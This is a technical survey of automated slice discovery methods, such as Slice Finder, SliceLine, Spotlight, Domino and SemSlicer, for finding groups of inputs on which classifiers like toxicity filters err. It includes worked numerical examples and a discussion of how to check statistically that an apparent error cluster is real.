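Some test sets record facts about each example, such as a person's occupation or the length of a comment. A program can then search combinations of these attributes for groups on which the classifier does badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents one such tool, Slice Finder. One of the paper's classifiers predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss, which rises as it gives the correct label a lower probability, is 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates. Giving each label a probability of 50% every time would produce a loss of 0.69.

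To judge whether a slice is bad enough to report, Slice Finder compares it with the rest of the data:

Effect size = √2 × (mean loss in slice − mean loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere)

An effect size of 1 means the two averages differ by about one standard deviation. Slice Finder checks single attributes first, then pairs, then larger combinations. It reports a slice if the effect size exceeds the user's threshold and the slice passes a significance test, and it adds further attributes only to slices that did not qualify. The reported slices therefore stay large and easy to describe.

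Checking every combination of attribute values is rarely practical. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about 3.5 billion slices (3²⁰ − 1), because each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder's stopping rule might hide the slices with the largest errors. Their method covers all combinations but skips those that cannot score well. If the error measure is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the score is:

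Score = α × (lift − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

The first part raises the score of slices with a high error rate and the second lowers the score of small slices, with α setting the balance. SliceLine returns only slices that score above 0, which is the score of the whole dataset. This requires α to be greater than 0.5, although the published pseudocode lists 0.5 as its value. At 0.5, the score is (n / slice size) × (error coverage − 1) / 2, which can't be positive because error coverage, the slice's share of all errors, is at most 1.

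Suppose the test set with 10,000 comments and 500 errors records four yes-or-no attributes. Let α be 0.95 and the minimum size be 100 comments, or 1% of the test set, which is SliceLine's default.

| Attribute | Comments | Errors | Lift | Effect size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions deafness | 200 | 80 | 8.0 | 0.95 | 4.20 |
| Contains a quotation | 1,000 | 120 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Under 100 characters | 4,000 | 260 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
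| Written by a new user | 500 | 20 | 0.8 | −0.05 | −1.14 |

With an effect size threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some experiments, Slice Finder would report the comments about deafness without dividing them further. SliceLine goes on to examine pairs of attributes. A pair cannot contain more comments or more errors than either of its attributes alone, so SliceLine can calculate the highest score the pair could have before counting the pair's comments and errors.

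| Pair | Most comments possible | Most errors possible | Highest score possible | Actual comments | Actual errors | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deafness, under 100 characters | 200 | 80 | 9.30 | 120 | 66 | 5.38 |
| Deafness, quotation | 200 | 80 | 9.30 | 30 | | Too small |
| Quotation, under 100 characters | 1,000 | 120 | 13.93 | 300 | 45 | 0.28 |
| New user, any other attribute | 500 | 20 | −1.14 | Not counted | | |

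The limit of 9.30 is the score a pair would get if it had only 100 comments but contained all 80 errors on comments about deafness. Pairs that include new users cannot reach a positive score, so SliceLine skips them. It also skips short comments that mention deafness and contain a quotation, because there can't be more than 30 of them. The best slice is short comments about deafness, with an error rate of 55%. Slice Finder would have stopped one step earlier, at 40%.

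*AutoSlicer* (2022) also discards small slices, but it first extends the remaining slices with the lowest p-values, whose high error rates would be least likely to arise by chance alone.

Chung and colleagues compared their search with two simpler approaches, a decision tree and k-means clustering, by giving random slices unreliable labels and checking which method found them. Their full search did better than the decision tree, which divides the data into separate parts and so finds at most one of two overlapping slices. K-means did much worse. On real data its groups had effect sizes around zero, so grouping similar examples without looking at the errors helped little.

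Slice Finder's published tests used tables of census and credit card data. To use such a tool on text, an auditor must first compute attributes, for example from word lists or estimates of dialect. The tool can then find only slices defined by those attributes.

### A movable region of high loss

Embeddings remove the need to list attributes in advance. d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search the embedding that the classifier itself computes in its last layer before the verdict. They look for a compact region where the average loss is high. Each example gets a weight that depends on its distance d from the region's centre:

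Weight = max(1 − τ × d², 0)

The number τ sets how narrow the region is. If τ is 0.25, an example at the centre has weight 1, an example at distance 1 has weight 0.75, and examples at distance 2 or more have weight 0. The program starts with a region that covers the whole dataset, then moves and narrows it to maximise the weighted average loss. The total weight must stay above a minimum, because otherwise the region would shrink to the single worst example. To find a second region, the program lowers the losses of the examples in the first region and starts again.

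The minimum size of a region is a matter of judgement. d’Eon and colleagues chose 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. Regions with about 0.1% were too small to show a common feature, and regions with 10% included too many examples that the classifier handled well.

In one test, they ran the method on 20,000 Amazon reviews with a sentiment classifier trained on English sentences. The first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently labelled negative. The second held long-winded reviews of novels. The third held reviews that mentioned customer service, such as returns, and the classifier confidently labelled these negative even when the customer was pleased.

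The patterns were hard to see from reading the reviews, so the researchers listed words that were unusually frequent in each region. Almost all the reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled, so just selecting those would not have worked. Results were less clear for a second text model, which answers questions about Wikipedia articles. Its regions contained unusually many questions on packet switching and civil disobedience but had little other structure.

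The method depends on what the classifier's last layer represents. d'Eon and colleagues mention a classifier that identifies birds by their background. Its last-layer embedding would mostly describe backgrounds, so a search in it would have trouble separating types of bird.

### Domino, step by step

Domino, the method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, usually relies on a separate embedding model, so an auditor who sees only the classifier's outputs can use it. It has three steps:

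1. Embed every test example with a model such as CLIP, which AdaVision also uses.
2. Divide the examples into slices according to their embeddings, correct labels and predictions.
3. Describe each slice with the phrase whose embedding fits it best.

The second step uses a mixture model. This assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden slices, and that each slice has a typical location in the embedding, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. For each example, the probability of belonging to slice j is proportional to:

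P(slice j) × P(embedding | slice j) × [P(label | slice j) × P(prediction | slice j)]^γ

The program alternates between estimating these probabilities and updating the description of each slice until the fit stops improving. The exponent γ determines how much the classifier's mistakes matter compared with the content.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags a harmless comment. Slice A consists mostly of harmless comments that the filter flags, and slice B mostly of harmless comments that it passes. The slices are the same size, but the comment's embedding is ten times as likely under B. The prediction "flagged" has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and the label "harmless" is equally likely under both.

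| γ | Relative weight of A | Relative weight of B | Probability of slice A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |

At 0, Domino would sort by content alone. A very high γ would put all false positives together, whatever they were about.

For the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common label. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of misclassified birds might be "bird". The remainder should represent what distinguishes these birds from others. Domino then searches a long list of phrases and picks the one whose embedding is closest in direction to the remainder.

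Domino recovered 36% of the 1,235 planted slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. For natural images, it ranked the planted slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of fault. The name was in the top ten for about half the slices.

The choice of embedding explains part of the result. On trained models for natural images, CLIP's embedding gave almost 15 points more precision than the classifier's own last layer, but so did an embedding from an image model trained without text. The advantage was much smaller when the classifier relied on an irrelevant feature. The classifier's own embedding probably contains that feature, since the classifier uses it.

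A crude method that only grouped examples by correct label and prediction beat Domino's mixture model on slices of that kind. It put all false positives in one group and all false negatives in another, which is enough when a single shortcut causes most of the false positives or most of the false negatives. On the other two types of slice in natural images, Domino's mean precision was 64%, about twice that of the next best method.

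d’Eon and colleagues doubt one of the comparisons. Domino's published results for Spotlight were worse than they had seen in their own work, and they suspect that the training settings were unsuitable. Later benchmarks do not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues report that Spotlight found 79% of the planted weaknesses in an artificial task with squares, against 64% for Domino. In image tests by Konforti and colleagues, however, Spotlight's precision was at most 25%, far below Domino's.

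### A line between right and wrong predictions

A simpler way to use embeddings is to train a second classifier to predict where the first one fails. Jain and colleagues do this with a linear separator, which scores an example with embedding z as w · z + b. Training chooses w and b so that correct predictions tend to score on one side of zero and errors on the other. The vector w then points from successes towards failures in the embedding space. Konforti and colleagues describe the method as finding such a direction for each class in CLIP's embedding space.

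An auditor can sort the examples by score and read those at the failing end. But one direction can represent only one gradual change. If a filter wrongly flags both counter-speech and medical questions, and the two lie in different parts of the embedding, the separator's direction will be a compromise between them. Wang and colleagues do not count this method as slice discovery because it ranks examples for a single failure mode and can't return several slices.

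### Errors with the same cause in the training data

All of these searches treat errors as related when the inputs or the verdicts are similar. Wang and colleagues instead ask whether the same training examples led to both errors. They estimate how much the loss on a test example z would change if the developer removed a training example z′ and trained the model again. Retraining once for every example would take far too long, so they use an approximation:

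Influence of z′ on z = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient, which shows how the loss on an example responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H describes how the loss curves around the trained model. A test example's full explanation would contain one influence for each training example, possibly millions. Wang and colleagues compress it into an influence embedding of about 100 numbers, chosen so that multiplying two embeddings approximately reproduces the influence. They then group the test examples with k-means.

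If we consider only the model's last layer, the similarity between two test examples reduces to a product of two factors:

Similarity = [(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

The first factor compares the mistakes. Each mistake is y − p, where y is the correct label written as a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. The second factor compares the examples' embeddings, x and x′. Suppose a filter gives a harmless comment about deafness a toxicity score of 0.8. With the labels in the order harmless, toxic, y − p is (1, 0) − (0.2, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.8). We can compare this comment with three others about deafness.

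| Other comment | y′ − p′ | First factor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, toxicity score 0.90 | (0.90, −0.90) | 1.44 |
| Harmless, toxicity score 0.05 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.08 |
| Toxic, toxicity score 0.20 | (−0.80, 0.80) | −1.28 |

The two false positives are close together, while the missed toxic comment is far from them even though it has the same topic. A search by content alone would group all four together.

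Grouping by cause can also join errors whose content has little in common. One slice from an image classifier contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that raised the loss on this slice the most all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. Grouping by cause comes closer to "wrong for the same reason" than grouping by topic does, and it suggests which training data to change. A person still has to work out which feature of those training images caused the errors.

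On the models with planted faults, influence embeddings beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and fault. In the task with squares, they found 91% of the weaknesses, but 15% of the slices they returned were false, compared with 7% for Domino. For text, Wang and colleagues tested the news classifier discussed earlier but planted no faults in it, so the result doesn't show how many real clusters the method would recover.

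*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of evidence about causes, the model's behaviour. It tests language models that repair software and groups tasks by measures such as how often the model moved between editing and checking. The models succeeded or failed more consistently within these groups than within those from ordinary clustering. However, classifiers leave no comparable record of their work unless they write out their reasoning.

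### Descriptions for groups of texts

It takes a person longer to find what twenty long reviews have in common than to see that twenty photographs all show snow. *SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model for this step. It first takes the 1% or 2% of texts with the highest losses and groups them with k-means, using the classifier's embedding. It forms about √(n/2) groups from n texts, so 200 texts would form ten. GPT-3 then generates a short label for each group from its texts.

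Large groups produced uninformative labels such as "customer reviews of products", so Rajani and colleagues split them until each had fewer than 25 texts. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on all test reviews that matched a label, including those it had classified correctly. The lifts below are calculated from their figures for three sentiment classifiers.

| Label | Matching reviews | Accuracy on them | Overall accuracy | Lift |
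|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: waterfront businesses | 11 | 72% | 95% | 5.6 |
| Yelp: clubs | 574 | 90% | 95% | 2.0 |
| Amazon: SD cards | 13 | 61% | 89% | 3.5 |
| Amazon: the book *Eragon* | 28 | 67% | 89% | 3.0 |
| IMDB: films starring "Bill" | 644 | 79% | 86% | 1.5 |
| IMDB: mystery films | 72 | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |

Most of these slices are weak error clusters at best. The classifier classified 90% of club reviews correctly, and the highest lift comes from three mistakes on eleven reviews. The lifts are also probably too high, because the reviews matching a label include the errors that led to it.

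The cluster labels may have missed the real pattern, since a topic is easier to name than a type of mistake. When Rajani and colleagues read high-loss Yelp reviews themselves, they noticed that several customers had expected a bad experience but had a good one. They then used the tool to find more reviews like these. "Reviews that begin with low expectations" would be a better description than "reviews of clubs", and an auditor could test it by writing new reviews of that kind. Cluster labels such as "terrible food" on reviews marked as positive also exposed mistakes in the test set.

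### Compact slices, including slices of toxic comments

Most methods encourage similarity within a slice only indirectly, through clustering. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure it and make it part of the goal. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding, then count the links that stay inside a slice:

Compactness = links within the slice / examples in the slice

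Four comments with six links among them have a compactness of 1.5, while four scattered comments with one link have a compactness of 0.25. The program chooses the examples that maximise total loss plus λ times the number of internal links, up to a maximum slice size. A small λ favours the worst errors, and a large one favours closely linked examples.

Yu and colleagues searched for error clusters in a toxicity classifier, a version of BERT, using comments from the collection that Borkan and colleagues published. They searched toxic and non-toxic comments separately. PlaneSpot, one of the methods they compared, clusters comments using a two-dimensional version of the classifier's embedding and the classifier's confidence.

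| Source of comments | Accuracy on toxic comments | Accuracy on non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 61.2% | 90.9% |
| Slice from Spotlight | 48.6% | 91.0% |
| Slice from Domino | 56.1% | 87.9% |
| Slice from PlaneSpot | 46.3% | 96.5% |
| Slice from Yu and colleagues' method | 25.2% | 60.8% |

The new method found a slice of non-toxic comments with a false positive rate of 39.2%, which is 4.3 times the rate for all non-toxic comments. The slices from Spotlight and PlaneSpot were no worse than average, so those methods failed to find an error cluster here.

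To describe the slice of toxic comments, Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from all toxic comments. The slice appeared to contain detailed arguments in defence of minorities, which the researchers checked by reading the comments. They suggest that the classifier treats very positive attitudes towards minorities as a sign that a comment is harmless, even when it is toxic. Ten comments are weak evidence for that explanation, and the researchers did not change the attitude in a comment to test whether the classifier's prediction changed.

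The method also did better than Domino at finding planted faults in images. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for influence embeddings. The mean precision-at-10 from both studies is below.

| Planted fault | Domino, as tested by Wang and colleagues | Influence embeddings | Domino, as tested by Yu and colleagues | Compact slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant feature tied to a label | 45% | 55% | 36% | 47% |
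| Rare examples | 40% | 65% | 53% | 61% |
| Wrong labels | 60% | 67% | 52% | 61% |

Both newer methods beat Domino, but the table can't show which of them is better, because Domino's results differ by 8 to 13 points between the two studies, about as much as some of the improvements over Domino.

### Concepts, reports and metadata

Konforti and colleagues try to explain a classifier's errors through its own steps. Their method, CB-SLICE, works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derive the label from those predictions alone. Every error must therefore come from predicting a concept wrongly or from deriving the wrong label from correct concepts.

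CB-SLICE changes one predicted concept at a time and measures how much the final prediction changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and groups the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. In one group, a model had mistaken land birds for water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds pictured on water, so background alone did not explain the errors.

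In another slice, every important concept was correct but the combination was rare in training. The two kinds of slice need different repairs, and a description of the images would not show which kind a slice is. On four image datasets, CB-SLICE had a precision-at-10 of 78% to 100%, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. The method requires a model of this special design and a complete list of concepts. Konforti and colleagues did not test it on text. It also groups only errors, so an auditor has to measure each slice's error rate separately.

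HiBug2, a 2025 method used for comparison, applies Slice Finder's approach to data without recorded attributes. It generates attributes that describe the dataset, then checks the classifier's performance on combinations of them. Its precision in these tests was only 20% to 60%.

Medical images often come with written reports and metadata, such as the angle of an x-ray. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* feeds these into Domino's mixture model along with the image. Its tests used three chest x-ray classifiers, each with a planted fault.

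| Information used | Irrelevant feature | Rare examples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Report and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| Metadata | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| No slices, all errors together | 47% | 30% | 67% |

The figures are again precision-at-10, except in the last row, which gives the share of all errors that had the planted attribute. Metadata did best on rare examples because these were side views, and the metadata records the view. With wrong labels, more than half of the runs on metadata alone found no valid slice. The test sets had only 300 images, with 60 (20%) in the affected group. Raising that share to 30% improved every version.

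To explain the errors, the program looks for words that appear more often with them than with correct predictions of the same class. It found "tube" and "line" where the planted feature was a medical device. For one fault in frontal x-rays it found "portable", which is relevant because portable machines take frontal images. The same comparison would work on the texts in any slice, and it requires no language model.

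### What each method needs and cannot see

Every method here needs labelled examples and the classifier's predictions on them. Beyond that, their requirements differ.

| Method | Also needs | Likely to miss | Tested on text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder, SliceLine | Recorded attributes | Clusters that no attribute describes | No, on tables |
| Spotlight | The classifier's last layer | Differences that the classifier ignores | Yes, reviews and questions |
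| Domino | A good embedding for the type of data | Differences absent from that embedding | By Yu and colleagues, on comments |
| Influence embeddings | The training data and the model's internals | Errors whose influence the approximation gets wrong | Yes, news |
| SEAL | The last layer and a language model | Errors made with low confidence | Yes, reviews |
| Compact slices | A good embedding | Clusters spread widely across it | Yes, comments |
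| CB-SLICE | A concept bottleneck model | Causes outside the list of concepts | No |

An embedding can also place an error cluster among inputs the classifier handles well. For example, counter-speech that quotes hate would probably be close to hateful sentences that a filter correctly flags. Domino could still separate the two by label, and influence embeddings could separate them by the type of mistake, but a search that used only content would mix the errors with correct predictions.

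No method can find a cluster that is missing from the test set, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Mistakes that the classifier shares with the annotators also stay hidden. Small clusters are almost as hard to find. If 0.1% of the comments in a test set of 5,000 are on some subject, there will be about five of them, and an error rate of 40% would mean two errors. SliceLine would exclude this slice as too small, and Spotlight's usual region for text would be fifty times its size. An auditor who suspects a cluster of errors on such a subject would do better to collect more comments about it before running any of these programs.

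## How can an auditor tell a real cluster from chance?

An auditor who examines enough slices will find some with high error rates even if the classifier's errors are random. The best check is to write down what the suspected cluster contains and then measure the error rate on new inputs that fit the description. A high rate on those inputs is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cluster can still be false for other reasons, such as wrong labels.

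### Chance in a large search

Suppose a filter errs on 5% of comments, whatever they are about. A slice of 20 comments will usually contain one error or none, but a few slices will contain more:

P(4 or more errors in 20) = 1 − P(0, 1, 2 or 3 errors) = 1 − 0.984 ≈ 1.6%

Four errors would be good evidence of a cluster if the auditor had chosen the slice in advance. But a search over 1,000 independent slices of this size would find about 16 with four or more errors by chance, each with an apparent lift of at least 4.

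With a correction for multiple tests, a slice needs more errors to count as a cluster. To see the drawback, suppose 20 of the 1,000 slices are real clusters with an error rate of 40%, and the other 980 have the usual 5%.

| Errors required in a slice of 20 | Expected false clusters | Expected real clusters found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.6 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 19.0 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 17.5 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 15.0 |

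The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false cluster below 5%, each slice must have a result that would occur by chance less than 0.005% of the time, which here takes seven errors. This threshold misses a quarter of the real clusters and would miss more than 90% of clusters with an error rate of 20%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false clusters among those reported. With a limit of 5%, it would require about six errors here.

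Both corrections need the number of tests in advance, which an auditor rarely knows during a search. Chung and colleagues therefore use alpha-investing in Slice Finder, their tool for searching combinations of attributes. The program starts with a budget of false-alarm probability, uses some on each test and regains some whenever a slice proves significant. It tests large slices first because they are the most likely to pass. On census data, alpha-investing and Benjamini-Hochberg detected more of the real slices than Bonferroni, but also reported more false ones.

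The same error rate is much stronger evidence in a larger slice. Forty errors in 200 comments is also a rate of 20%, but the probability of getting that many by chance is less than one in a billion. *FreaAI* (2021), a tool for finding weak slices, favours large slices partly for this reason. But an auditor who looks only at significance may end up with large slices that are barely worse than average. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing groups, picks the groups to display by adding each group's rank for significance to its rank for the size of the gap.

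Corrections for multiple testing work poorly when a program builds slices around the errors, because nobody can say how many tests to correct for. Domino, for example, uses the classifier's mistakes to decide which inputs belong together, so it chooses from an enormous number of possible groups and returns a few of the worst. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing one description on a fresh sample. Those inputs had no influence on the description, so the size of the original search no longer matters.

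### How many fresh inputs are enough?

An auditor can often tell an error rate of 20% from one of 5% with about 30 to 40 fresh inputs. The calculation requires choosing how many inputs to test and how many errors count as a pass.

| Fresh inputs | Errors needed to pass | Chance that a slice with 5% errors passes | Chance that a cluster with 20% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 59% |
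| 27 | 4 | 4.4% | 82% |
| 38 | 5 | 4.0% | 90% |

If the auditor tested each of the 16 false clusters from the search above on 27 fresh comments, fewer than one would pass on average. Twenty comments are enough for a cluster with a 40% error rate, which would pass 98% of the time. Smaller differences require many more inputs, and separating a 10% error rate from a 5% one about as reliably as in the middle row takes roughly 160.

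These figures hold only if the auditor sets both numbers beforehand and draws the inputs at random from those that fit the description. Stopping as soon as the fourth error appears, or continuing until it does, makes a false alarm more likely. Inputs from an adaptive search don't count as a fresh sample.

If a description fails on a fresh sample and the auditor rewrites it to fit the new errors, the rewritten description needs to be tested on new inputs. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that analysts who repeatedly use the same held-out data can easily overfit to it, and offers an algorithm for reusing it safely. In *The Generic Holdout* (2018), analysts form hypotheses on one part of the data and get only a yes or no answer when they test them on the held-out part. A simpler approach is to split the data once. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues,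 2025) looks for a language model's weaknesses on one set of questions and measures its accuracy on a separate set.

### How often people's descriptions are right

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slice discovery methods lead people to correct conclusions. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and looked at five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each search covered only photographs that contained the object in question, so every error was a missed object.

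For each object, the researchers took four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, which also groups errors by their embeddings. As a baseline, they made four more by picking missed objects at random. Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each saw 12 of the 60 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at 20 photographs, described one group on which they thought the model did badly, and marked the photographs that fitted their description. Three students judged each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

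To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that did match, without knowing which method had led to the description or whether the model had recognised the object. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object. They considered 15 matching photographs enough, and found at least that many for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

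Seventy of the 136 descriptions (51%) were correct. The researchers repeated the check in two other ways, and the share depended on both the method and how they did the check.

| Check | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching photographs against typical ones (main check) | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Matching photographs against all photographs of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
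| As above, but searching for photographs that fit the description better than the object's name alone | 89% | 67% | 48% |

Domino came first in all three checks and was significantly better than random errors each time. In the main check, PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could be due to chance. The differences between rows are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages. CLIP tends to return clear, central views of an object, which are easy for a model to recognise. The model recognised 88% of the broccoli in the photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical but only 58% of all the broccoli.

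The researchers also drew the matching photographs from the same test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched. Some of the errors that suggested a description may therefore have been counted again as evidence for it, so the success rates could be lower on new photographs.

How well a description fitted its slice was a poor guide to whether it was correct. Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random ones, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs, compared with 9 for the random slices. But 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two methods. Participants also often disagreed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of these slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones.

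### The errors in a slice and the group in its name

A description can fit a slice perfectly and still be wrong because the slice contains only part of the group. Suppose a test set has 300 comments about cycling and the filter gets 15 of them wrong, its usual 5%. A slice discovery method returns 20 of these comments, including 12 of the errors. Anyone reading the slice will see comments about cycling with an error rate of 60%. Yet the filter handles cycling as well as any other subject, and the 280 comments needed to see this are outside the slice.

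Johnson and colleagues think slice discovery methods make this mistake likely because they are designed to return groups with many errors. The auditor must therefore collect the other comments about cycling.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for this step that uses language models to find every text that fits a description. The auditor supplies a set of texts and a word or phrase, such as "Muslim". SemSlicer turns the phrase into a question ("Is the text related to Muslim?") and can add eight sample texts with answers from a strong language model. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for each text in the set. In the paper's example, this finds comments about Saudi Arabia and Turkey that a search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss. Among hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of those about location,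 and searching for a list of related words and phrases found 65%.

The researchers tested SemSlicer on four datasets, using 26 slices whose members were already known. F1 combines the precision and recall of the collected slice. The costs are for searching 6,000 online comments.

| Version | Average F1 | Cost per slice |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.0 | $0.26 |
| Question and eight examples answered by a stronger model | 71.6 | $1.69 |
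| The same, with a person editing the question | 75.9 | $9.56 |

Crowdworkers would cost about $432 for the same job. However, scores varied widely around the averages. The middle version scored 85.4 on HateCheck's short sentences but 56.8 on real comments from Borkan and colleagues' collection. Some of those apparent mistakes may be annotation errors. Yang, Hong and colleagues reviewed 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in a slice and the annotators had not, and judged that 24 did belong. One was a comment about Pride in the slice on gay people.

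Even an imperfect slice can expose a cluster. If 60% of the collected comments belong to a cluster with a 20% error rate and the rest have the usual 5%, the measured rate will be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%. The stray comments lower the measured error rate but would not normally create a false cluster. In the study, classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 true slices. Tests on the slices SemSlicer collected identified all seven and gave one false alarm. The researchers used a 5% threshold for each of the 26 tests and report no correction for multiple tests, so one of the seven could be a chance result.

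SemSlicer doesn't look at the classifier's errors when it collects a slice, which removes the bias in the cycling example. For a truly fresh test, the auditor should also run SemSlicer on new comments rather than the ones that contained the original errors. Someone must then supply correct labels, but only for the 30 or 40 comments the test requires.

### False clusters that pass a test on fresh inputs

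A high error rate on fresh inputs from a slice shows that something is producing apparent errors there, but the auditor may still have described the cluster incorrectly, and the classifier may not be at fault.

| Problem | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Annotators marked harmless jokes by deaf writers as toxic | Have others relabel the texts without seeing the old labels or the classifier's verdicts |
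| Name too broad | "Disability", when the filter fails only on deafness | Measure the error rate for each part of the group |
| Name too narrow | "Deaf footballers", when the filter fails on deafness in general | Remove one part of the description at a time |
| Confounding property | The comments are mostly short, and the filter fails on short comments | Compare with other comments of the same length |
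| Unrealistic tests | Generated sentences that no user would write | Measure the error rate on real comments |
| Disagreement with the policy | The tester objects to a rule that the filter applies correctly | Have another person apply the written policy |

Labels from a language model need particular care. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares automatic judgements of 200 chatbot answers with those of a trained person. The two agreed on 80%, and the person rejected about 19% of the failures that the automatic judge reported. If such mistakes are concentrated in one kind of text, a fresh sample labelled by the same judge will reproduce the false cluster. The people who relabel the texts should also see some that the classifier apparently got right, because correcting only the apparent errors can only make the classifier look better.

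Zeng and colleagues avoid naming a weakness too broadly by arranging a model's abilities in a tree and testing each branch. If a model does badly on algebra but well on the basic arithmetic operations within it, their program does not report algebra as a weakness. It continues down the tree until it finds a group whose sufficiently large parts are all weak. An auditor can do the same by splitting comments about disability into those about deafness, blindness and so on.

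Names that are too narrow can make one cluster look like several and so exaggerate the number of faults. Slice Finder's most prominent results on census data included married people, husbands and wives as three separate slices, although nearly all the married people were also in one of the other two. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that repairing one slice also improved a model's accuracy on slices that overlapped with it, which suggests that the slices shared a weakness.

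A name must also let other people recognise the same inputs. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues taught 20 people automatically generated descriptions of the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5, an older language model. Eighteen of them became better at predicting its mistakes overall. But on questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not clearly fit. Before running a fresh test, an auditor can give the description to a colleague and check whether they both select the same comments.

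Confounding is easy to miss because a cluster's name may be accurate and its error rate high. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, note that differences between men and women in chest x-ray models often come from tubes and other support devices in the images. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) checks for such effects by reweighting the whole population to match the subgroup before comparing them.

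For example, suppose a filter errs on 20% of short comments and 4% of long ones. Short comments make up 10% of all comments but 75% of those about gardening. The filter's overall error rate is 5.6%, and its rate on gardening is 16%. Reweighting all comments to contain 75% short ones gives:

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 16%

The gap disappears after accounting for length, so the auditor should look for more errors among short comments on any subject. If the error rate on gardening comments were 30%, length would leave 14 percentage points unexplained. Matched sentences control for such differences by design, and using them shrank most of the apparent gaps in false positives between identity groups in Wang and Song's tests.

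The classifier's own prediction can be a confounder too. Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of a published discovery method to divide x-rays into 15 groups, partly by the model's predictions. In the worst group, the model detected 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. These x-rays mainly shared a high score from the model. In any group of x-rays that a classifier flags, it will seem to catch every case and clear nobody, so an auditor can learn little from these two figures about which patients are at risk. The auditor needs a description of the group that a person could apply without running the classifier.

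When the tests are generated, the auditor can search real comments for the same pattern. If none of 10,000 comments contains it, the pattern probably occurs in fewer than 0.03% of comments. The classifier's mistake is still real, but few users will encounter it unless someone exploits it.

Disagreements about policy are harder to settle by counting. If a second person applies the written rules and reaches the same verdicts as the classifier, the tester disagrees with the rules. This check would resolve many of the apparent errors that four language models shared on HateCheck, in which the models labelled abuse of individuals as hate speech. If the policy doesn't say whether such abuse is hate speech, the auditor should ask the policy's owners before reporting a cluster.

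### Automatic discovery or human-led search?

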